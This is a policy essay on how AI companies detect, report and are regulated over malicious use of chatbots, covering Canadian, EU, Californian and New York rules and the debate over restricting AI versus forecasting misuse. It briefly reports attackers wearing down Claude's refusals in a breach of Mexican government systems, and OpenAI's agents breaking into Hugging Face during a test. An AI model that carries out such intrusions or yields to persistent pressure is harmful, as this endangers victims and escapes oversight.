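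Diab opposes a duty to report, mainly because he thinks AI companies lack the context to assess threats. People use violent language to write crime novels, play games and vent their frustration, and even health professionals who know a patient's history find it hard to predict violence. A company that faced penalties for staying silent would report ambiguous cases to protect itself. Since real attackers are very rare among users, most of these reports would concern harmless people. Police, who already struggle with large volumes of digital evidence, would have to investigate the reports.

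The Tumbler Ridge case supports only part of this argument. OpenAI lacked important context, but the police had much of it, and the company could have helped them by passing on what it had seen. A reviewer can recognise that somebody better informed should look at a case without predicting whether the person will attack. Referral works only if the police receive few enough cases to examine each one properly. At two a day worldwide, they probably can. If a legal duty raised violence reports to the level of child-exploitation reports, an urgent warning could easily get lost.

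An independent triage agency might reduce that risk. Diab compares the idea to Canada's financial intelligence agency, which receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and decides which to pass on. He agrees that such an agency could reduce overreporting and make companies more accountable. But it would have only fragments of conversation unless it could consult police and medical records, which would create a new privacy problem. It would still depend on companies scanning their users' private conversations.

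A legal duty to report violence would not introduce surveillance to ChatGPT, because OpenAI already scans conversations without one. It could affect companies that monitor less. If the law also required companies to search for threats, it would extend surveillance to those companies' users. If the law instead followed the US child-exploitation rules, which require companies to report what they know about but not to look for it, a company could avoid the duty by looking less.

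In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, accepts that with hindsight, reporting the user to the police would have done more good than a ban. But he thinks the public should judge OpenAI by whether its procedures were sound and whether it followed them, and he notes that a minister had to call a meeting to find out what those procedures were. He wants companies to first publish their thresholds for going to the police and how many disclosures they make each year. If the thresholds are too strict, the government could then develop common standards.

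Geist also warns that a duty to report would be hard to confine to chatbots. The same reasoning would apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. Unlike these, a chatbot answers and can help a user develop a plan. That is a good reason to regulate its answers, but Geist treats this as separate from making companies monitor what users say.

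### What Canada has proposed

The government first threatened regulation if OpenAI did not change. On 10 June 2026, it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers AI chatbots. The bill is closer to Geist's position than to Van Dort's. It would make companies disclose how they decide whether to contact the police, but would not generally require them to report violent users.

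According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The service would also have to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. The same rule would apply to users who talk about suicide or self-harm.

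A novelist flagged by mistake under this rule would face an interruption instead of a visit from the police, so companies could respond to much weaker evidence. The rule might have put Van Rootselaar in touch with a person when she allegedly wrote that she was going to attack the mall. But she could have ignored the crisis service, and a detector might not flag a request that begins with "hypothetically" as an expression of intent.

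According to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, chatbot services would have to be open about their reporting thresholds in crisis situations. The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, would require social media services to describe their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and to give the number of notifications and the names of the agencies. The words "if any" mean that a service could comply without having any criteria. The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would receive the circumstances of each notification, but the public would not.

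GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* points out that the Commission could also issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. The Commission, which does not yet exist, may therefore decide the most disputed question, where to set the threshold. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for the most serious offences.

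Critics fear that companies would respond by policing their users more aggressively. An *Epoch Times* article on the bill's AI provisions argues that unclear obligations combined with large penalties would affect what people can say to a chatbot and make companies intermediaries between users and the police. The bill's disclosure rules would show the public whether referrals rose, but not whether the additional referrals were justified.

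The bill is not yet law. As of 5 December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (howardalaw, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Much of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of online hate. Resolving neither issue would determine when a chatbot company should call the police.

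At a hearing on 1 December, Geist supported the bill's duty on platforms to act responsibly but objected to how much the bill leaves undecided. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) counts 50 key decisions that the cabinet or the Commission would make later. DLA Piper expects that the bill could take years to come fully into force, even if Parliament passes it quickly.

After the Mother Jones report, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that courts could more easily hold AI companies to account. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or separate legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

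### Innocent users and their right to appeal

Monitoring can affect people it never flags. Diab argues that many people use chatbots to explore difficult emotions in private, and that they will hold back or stop if they think a remark could lead to a police report. He doesn't measure this effect, but it is plausible, and it could make people less safe as well as less free. Someone with violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them might avoid a conversation that could have led to professional help. Someone who does intend violence could switch to an open-weight model, where no provider would see the warning signs.

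Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, told Reuters that AI companies could become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement", with invasions of privacy falling hardest on already marginalised groups. Van Dort says that a police visit can escalate into serious harm even if the person has done nothing wrong. A provider in another country is unlikely to know how local officers will treat someone in a mental-health crisis.

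Some restrictions apply without any sign of bad intent. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even in answer to questions that look harmless. The company estimates users' ages partly from their behaviour. According to Constantin, an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can regain full access by confirming their age through Persona, an outside verification company. This requires the adult to provide more personal information.

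A user who loses an account can appeal to OpenAI, which now takes appeals through an online form and offers further routes in the UK, Australia and Brazil for decisions that fall under local regulation. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company may tell users the reasons for its decision, but it does not have to. The number of successful appeals would help show how often OpenAI bans people by mistake, but the company has not committed to including it in the Community Safety Report.

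Appeals work for bans because the company can restore an account. The company cannot undo a police visit or 54 days in custody, and a user may not know that it has referred them to the police. Under Bill C-34, when a social media service told a user what it had done about their post after someone else flagged it, the service would have to leave out any report to the police. This would keep a dangerous person from destroying evidence, but it would also mean that an innocent person could not correct a misunderstanding before officers arrived.

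## What can governments require or find out for themselves?

Canada's bill focuses on users who may hurt themselves or others. A government that wants to know how well AI companies detect hackers, fraudsters and weapon builders needs other powers. It could require providers to monitor for malicious use, report serious incidents, allow audits or verify their customers' identities. It could also collect data itself, or help companies warn each other about an attacker. By December 2026, lawmakers in the EU, California and New York had relied mostly on incident reports, and the two states had defined incidents so narrowly that most known malicious use does not qualify.

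### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to companies that offer AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

In the EU, high-risk AI systems include software for selecting job applicants or deciding who gets into a school. Providers will have to collect data on how these systems perform throughout their life ("post-market monitoring") and report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The EU has delayed these obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

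Even then, these rules will cover little malicious use. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk when a criminal uses it for extortion.

The rules for the most capable models matter more. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to assess and reduce such risks, track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This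 definition depends on the result, so it can include harm that a user intended.

The Act itself has few provisions on malicious use, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, but the accompanying Code of Practice requires extensive measures against it. The code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of large-scale manipulation. They also agree to monitor their models after release, for instance by analysing logs in ways that protect privacy or by looking for signs of their models in known malware.

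The code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. A company must send its first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that detects misuse late can report it late without breaking the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined in 2025, so it is still bound by the Act but can choose another way to comply.

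### What counts as an incident in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has additional rules for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

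The legal text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines such an incident mainly as harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A cyberattack, theft or extortion also has to happen with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition therefore fits attacks a model carries out on its own much better than attacks directed by a criminal. GTG-1002's largely autonomous espionage campaign came closer than most to meeting the oversight condition, but Anthropic reported only a handful of successful break-ins and no damage near the required scale.

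The condition about human oversight doesn't apply when a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so SB 53 does cover that kind of malicious use. But this type of incident requires "harm resulting from" the risk, so a company that stopped a weapons plot before it caused harm would apparently not have to report it.

SB 53 also puts the duty to report on whoever trained the model. If a criminal uses a model through another company's cloud service, the developer may never see the requests, and the cloud company has no duty to report them unless it is also a frontier developer.

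Neither state directly requires companies to monitor their users. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular safety standards but asks developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that promises less has less to comply with. If a company's framework commits it to screening requests for help with biological weapons, California could penalise the company for failing to do so.

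AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write a particular detector into law, since the best design of 2025 was obsolete by early 2026, but it is a weaker reason to let companies decide whether to monitor at all.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a critical safety incident matches California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but companies have only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours can start before a developer is certain that an incident has happened. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the clause, which requires only that the developer learn facts supporting a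 "reasonable belief" that one has.

Large developers must also register by 1 January through a portal that the state opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027.

| Scheme | Who must act | Main duty | Start | Does it reach malicious use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed purposes | Monitor; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 | Rarely |
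| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Providers of the most capable general models | Reduce risks; report serious incidents without undue delay | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Monitor after release; first report within 2 to 15 days | August 2025 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | January 2026 | Only in catastrophes, mainly those involving weapons |
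| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | January 2027 | As in California |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Form safety teams; hire outside auditors | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |

### How many incidents have companies reported?

The public doesn't know how many reports California has received in almost a year. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law and instead requires an annual summary that combines and anonymises them. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's official tracking page, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none as filed. New York's first summary is due a year later, according to PolicyRisk. In the EU, companies report to the AI Office, not to the public.

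California's total could well be zero. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. No malicious user was involved, but the case showed how high the reporting threshold is. At an August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

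In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The bill would also require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Lowering the threshold would not by itself cover large data thefts, because they usually cause no physical injuries.

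In both states, the reporting deadline starts only once a company learns of an incident, so a company can avoid having to report by not looking for incidents. California's whistleblower rules partly counter this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees who report that their company has kept quiet about an incident. New York's law has no such protection, according to Davis Polk.

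### Can auditors test the monitoring?

An incident report can show that monitoring failed in one case. To measure how often it fails, an auditor could, for example, plant test accounts or sample accounts that scored just below a detector's threshold. The auditor needs access to the provider's records and permission to publish unwelcome findings.

Companies don't always give that access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and another research group investigate. The two groups could cover only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity well before then. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, according to Mission Local. Under similar terms, an investigation of malicious users a company had missed couldn't assess its safeguards or its response, which are the most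 important things to examine.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of leading AI companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 requires none. Newsom has since signed two laws that prepare for audits without making them compulsory. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November 2026, Newsom's administration proposed compulsory independent testing at every stage, including after release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature hasn't yet adopted the proposal.

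The federal government is relying on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire their auditors before they know what the auditors must check. Detection of malicious users would be an obvious requirement, but an auditor could review a company's written procedures without testing whether its detectors work.

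The AI Office has stronger legal powers. It can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint experts to do so. Whether it uses these powers well will depend on expertise, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to provide the technical staff and money this work requires.

### Checking who rents the computers

Malicious users who run the largest open-weight models often have to rent machines from a cloud company. A government could require that company to check who they are.

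The US has tried to write such a rule since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers to hide their location. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The department proposed both requirements in January 2024 but had not finalized them when Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office.

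A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may slow Chinese developers down, but it concerns who gets the computing power rather than what they use it for, and it does little to expose a fraudster in Cambodia or a hacker in Mexico.

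A general identity check would give investigators a name to start from after an attack. It would not produce a warning beforehand, because a cloud company may know its customer's name but nothing about the customer's work. Criminals could also use a front company, a stolen identity or a cloud service in another country. A rule for cloud companies might not cover people who only send requests to a model such as Claude, since they aren't renting a server.

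### Passing on warnings

A report to a government helps other companies only if someone passes on the relevant part. SB 53 allows officials to send reports to California's legislature and governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That list doesn't include other states or AI companies, even though the same attacker may be using several companies' models.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a platform that already connects financial regulators. New York's AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, so it could use this platform without waiting for a new one. This would help regulators compare what companies tell each of them, but an AI company would still have to rely on private channels to learn about an attacker.

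In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. That July, the Trump administration proposed a centre for sharing warnings about AI security, modelled on those that banks and electricity companies use. Governments can help most by clarifying which details companies may lawfully share. An attacker's technical traces, such as a server address or a piece of malware, are often enough for another company to search its own logs, and they reveal less about innocent users than whole conversations would.

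### Connecting use with harm

Incident reports describe single events. For a broader view, Stein and colleagues wanted governments to link three kinds of records: which products and industries use a model, what people do with it, and what incidents and social effects follow. Providers hold most of the usage data, while police, hospitals and banks see the effects. Governments would need to combine the two to learn which uses lead to harm and which safeguards would have helped.

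Most of the figures they suggest requesting first are economic, such as the number of users or the amount of use by sector and region. They also suggest recording the purpose of each request and how far an AI system can use other software, which helps to judge how independently it could act. They cite Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require data from businesses, as authority to demand such figures.

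The same idea could work for cybercrime. Suppose a hospital reports a break-in to a government security agency. The agency takes the attackers' server addresses and malware from the hospital's systems and asks AI providers to search their logs for them. Each provider reports how many accounts matched and how many of those it had already flagged. After a few hundred such cases, the agency could estimate the detectors' recall. It would need only counts from the providers, although it might want names later for a criminal investigation. The method would miss attackers who used open-weight models or whose provider had already deleted its logs.

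Governments have adopted parts of the proposal since 2024. The EU now requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models. California accepts reports from companies and the public through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The portal is a modest version of another proposal, for an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm from AI. California's officials must review the companies' reports but may ignore the public's.

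Information linking use to harm is still missing. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It does not require them to send regular data on how customers use the models.

### What news reports can show

Governments can also learn from public sources. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI incidents and sorts them by industry, type of harm and who was affected. The monitor doesn't rely on companies to report incidents, and it covers countries that have no reporting law.

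The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* is dated 25 February 2026, the day after Gambit Security's first public post. The OECD monitor was therefore fast once the press had the story. But an AI system wrote the entry's summary, which places the theft between December and January, while according to Gambit's later technical report the campaign continued until mid-February. The entry also mentions that authorities denied the breach, but relies on the press and expert analysis to conclude that it happened.

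News coverage is good evidence that a kind of misuse exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because journalists write about unusual cases and a rise in the number of stories may only mean that the subject has become fashionable. If a bank quietly refunds victims of AI-written scams, those cases will not appear in data based on news reports. Bengio and colleagues report that the harms from fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity is scarce.

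### Would an official have heard about the Mexican breach?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said when it first noticed the attacker, whose campaign lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The dates below assume that both companies knew by 24 February, when Gambit went public. If either company knew earlier, its deadline would have been earlier.

| Scheme | Would it have required a report? | When an official would have heard |
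|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Almost certainly not, because a person directed the attack | Never; by 11 March if it had applied |
| New York RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force and has the same definition | Never; by 27 February if it had applied |
| EU Act and Code of Practice | Doubtful, because the victims were outside the EU | By 1 March if the five-day deadline applied |
| White House accord | No, because it came seven months later | Never |
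| Identity checks by cloud companies | No, because they only record who a customer is | Only if an investigator asked |
| OECD monitor | It collects news and requires no reports | 25 February |

The newspaper-based monitor would have flagged the theft before any law required a report, but still about ten days too late to interrupt it. The attacker typed more than 1,000 prompts, so the human-oversight condition alone probably rules out a required report under SB 53. The theft of tax records might also fall short of the $1 billion damage threshold, because copied data is hard to value.

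An earlier warning would have required a different trigger, such as a detector that flagged the conversation in which the attacker overcame Claude's objections. If a law required companies to report a suspected attack on a government within 72 hours, and Anthropic had recognised one on 27 December, when the break-ins began, a report would have been due on 30 December. The attacker was then still breaking into the first six government bodies and had weeks of work ahead. Even so, an American regulator would have had to pass the warning to the right people in Mexico in time for them to act.

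This trigger would also produce many more reports. After a second check, the imaginary provider with 1.2 billion weekly users still had about 21,700 flagged accounts each week, and more than half of them belonged to innocent people. If a law required a report on every one, the attacker in the Mexican campaign would be hard to find among them. A workable rule would have to require more evidence before a report was due, such as commands that had run on a victim's computer. Claude ran thousands of these in the Mexican campaign, so the evidence was in Anthropic's systems well before Gambit found it.

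### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Companies may object to the cost of monitoring and reporting. The two state laws limit this burden by applying only to developers of the largest models and reserving most duties for those that earn more than $500 million a year. Running a detector has also become much less expensive, according to Anthropic's own figures, though auditors and investigators cost more. New York will charge large developers a share of its office's expenses. This spares taxpayers but requires safeguards, because Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. The same concern applies to auditors whom the six companies choose and pay.

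The penalties may matter less to companies than the cost of compliance. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

A public report that explains how an attacker evaded a detector could teach others to do the same, and companies don't want competitors to see their weaknesses. But Stein and colleagues found that when governments promised full confidentiality in other industries, commercial interests could conflict with public safety. A regulator could keep the evasion method secret but publish the number of incidents, the kind of misuse, how the company detected it and how long that took, so that the public could judge whether detection was improving. SB 53 requires "anonymized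 and aggregated information", which could include all of this or only a single number.

Regulators also need enough staff to read the reports they receive. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A small staff can handle reports of a few catastrophes a year but not of thousands of suspected hackers, so a broader duty to report would need a system for sorting urgent cases from the rest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats such sorting as one of the choices that will shape how California manages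 AI risks for years. It also calls for ensuring that governments receive enough information on serious incidents, which is the more pressing problem while the reporting threshold is so high.

The most serious objection is the risk of state surveillance. People tell chatbots about their health, politics and private lives, and a government with direct access to these conversations could search them for critics as easily as for criminals. Incident reports and audits carry less of this risk because a company can describe an attack without handing over other users' conversations, and an auditor can examine samples on the company's premises. Stein and colleagues suggest using data that people have agreed to donate, or analysing records in ways that hide who wrote them. A duty to monitor is more intrusive because it could force companies to keep records they now delete.

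Governments can also be the malicious users, as the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi showed. If every report had to go to the authorities where the suspect lives, the people responsible could be warned and could learn how the company had found them.

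## Is it more realistic to predict misuse and limit the damage than to prevent it?

Under the existing reporting schemes, officials would have heard about the Mexican breach too late to stop the theft, if they heard at all. Some researchers expect more failures like this as AI spreads. They argue that companies and governments should do more to predict misuse and limit its damage, and rely less on keeping dangerous abilities away from malicious users.

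Prediction here means forecasting kinds of misuse, such as automated extortion. Predicting which people will commit crimes is different and much more dangerous. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger with an invented story about a man who posts angry rants against his government and buys smoke bombs for a protest. A "predictive civil disruption system" flags him, and the police officer who comes for him at work cites its 99.9% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the people the system flags could be innocent.

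The argument for prediction and mitigation has four steps:

1. AI abilities that only a few companies have today become cheaper and spread.
2. Monitoring covers only some models and some of their users.
3. Restricting and monitoring models therefore mostly delays misuse.
4. The delay does the most good if defenders use it to forecast attacks and prepare for them.

### How dangerous abilities spread

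Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the falling cost with a simple model of AI training:

performance = A(H(investment))

Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same computation, so the same performance costs less every year.

Improvements in hardware and algorithms multiply together to lower the cost of training AI systems. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 160 over four years. The actual cost of training a system to that accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021,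 a factor of at least 200. Language models have also become cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

The same improvements also let the richest developers get higher performance for the money they already spend. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect these developers to discover dangerous abilities first and others to acquire them later. They call the time in between a "critical period" for building defences. This period can be much shorter than training costs alone would suggest, because someone who downloads an open-weight model does not pay to train it.

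No one can monitor these abilities everywhere. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that because models can run on local hardware, detecting their misuse for weapons of mass destruction "has gone out the window". This claim is too broad, because the strongest models still run on providers' computers, but it is true of any group that runs a good enough model privately.

### What a delay is worth

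*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, distinguishes two things a government might try to control. One is the frontier, meaning the best AI systems at any given time. These always need enormous computing power, so a regulator can keep track of the few companies that build them. The other is a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the US power grid. Once one model reaches that level, building another that matches it gets cheaper every year.

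Preventing misuse usually means controlling a fixed ability. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious users indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, secure the files of dangerous models and build in technical safeguards. Toner accepts that each measure may have a place, but she would use them to gain time. She calls that time an adaptation buffer:

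adaptation buffer = date when an ability is widely available − date when people can clearly forecast it

In a hypothetical case, if a company's tests in January show that models will soon be able to break into a certain kind of industrial system, and an open-weight model can do it in September, defenders have eight months to prepare. Toner favours gaining more time both by delaying the spread of the ability and by forecasting it earlier.

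When she wrote, open models trailed closed ones by "months or years". In mid-2026, the British AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. A short gap strengthens the case against relying on prevention, but it also leaves less time to predict misuse and limit the damage.

Delaying misuse can also prevent it. A propagandist who cannot start a campaign until after election day has failed, and a fraudster may give up for good after two bans. The third step of the argument therefore holds best for determined people with time to spare.

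### Where the authors disagree

The main authors agree that restrictions on AI are not enough, but disagree about how much restriction is worth having. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restriction. It compares the two with climate policy, which tries both to cut emissions and to prepare for the warming that happens anyway. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to such preparation.

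The paper breaks the route to harm into stages: someone develops an ability, it becomes available, someone uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Companies and governments can intervene before each stage. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving away access, then sells the manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state. The manufacturer can make attacks harder to start by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make them less likely to succeed by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. It can plant false documents on its servers so that the foreign state learns less from the theft. None of these measures requires anyone to know which AI model the criminal used.

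Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model, because the model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. They accept that training models to refuse harmful requests discourages casual offenders. But they reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, partly because society would then depend on a single barrier that could fail suddenly. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

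In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the same two authors estimate that restrictions can gain a few months at most. They have no strong objection to modest measures such as voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. In practice, this is close to Toner's position.

| Work | View of restricting AI | Where effort should go |
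|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Worth exploring in risky areas, but unlikely to succeed fully on its own | Safer systems, responsible research, shared defences |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2023 | May be necessary where attack is much easier than defence | Oversight of the largest developers; use of their models for defence |
| Bernardi and colleagues, 2024 | Useful, but less feasible over time | A repeating cycle of assessing risks, choosing defences and measuring results |
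| Toner, 2025 | Useful as a limited delay | Large, urgent projects during the delay |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Rejected as a main strategy | Resilience, including wide access to AI for defenders |

They largely agree that abilities spread. The crux is whether defenders can keep up, and the answer may differ between hacking and biological weapons.

### What the 2018 forecasts got right

Brundage and 25 co-authors offer a good test of prediction because they wrote before there was much misuse to observe. They considered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at the Black Hat security conference expected one within 12 months.

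| Expected in 2018 | Found later |
|---|---|
| Chatbots win people's trust through long conversations | A Chinese studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps |
| Criminals estimate how much each victim might pay | The "Date Bait" scammers used OpenAI's models to produce such estimates every day |
| Attackers use AI to find software flaws faster | GTG-10007 found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
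| AI helps governments analyse mass surveillance data | A user with probable Chinese military links asked about behaviour on hundreds of cameras |
| AI-controlled robots or drone swarms attack people | Chatbot providers' records are a poor test |

The most impressive forecast was that attackers could use AI to create many versions of a malicious file and learn which ones escaped detection. They could test each version by uploading it to a public service that checks files with more than 60 security tools. Eight years later, Anthropic found the Russian group GTG-20006 running a similar loop with AI agents.

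Brundage and colleagues were only partly right to expect that AI would make attackers harder to identify. Several of the people caught on Claude and ChatGPT told the chatbot their employer, their role or their intentions. The researchers had also asked whether access through a central provider could allow wide use of AI while reducing malicious use. That arrangement makes records of these conversations possible.

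This success is easy to overstate. The authors attached no probabilities to their scenarios and said they did not intend them as definitive forecasts. A long list of plausible crimes will usually contain some that happen. The list was also a poor guide to timing. Its five-year horizon ended in early 2023, but Anthropic did not document a largely autonomous hacking campaign until November 2025. Someone who had used the list to decide what to protect would have chosen well, but could not have learned from it how soon the protections had to be ready.

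### How much warning monitoring gives

Monitoring can provide the dates that such forecasts lack, because a provider may see a new method while only a few people are using it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the autonomous style of attack it had documented the previous November had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Most of the hacking operations in its report used AI to carry out or coordinate attacks, not just to answer questions. Anyone can now download software, such as the PentAGI framework, that reproduces much of the system the November attackers had built around the model.

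Defenders had much less time than the ten months between the two reports, because the campaign against the Mexican government began in late December 2025, only weeks after Anthropic described the November case. Anthropic's August 2025 report on GTG-2002, the criminal who used Claude Code for extortion, had shown about four months earlier that one person with an AI agent could attack many organisations. Four months is enough to change passwords and disconnect forgotten servers, but probably not to rebuild a tax authority's computer systems. An American company's warning also can't help a Mexican water utility unless someone passes it on.

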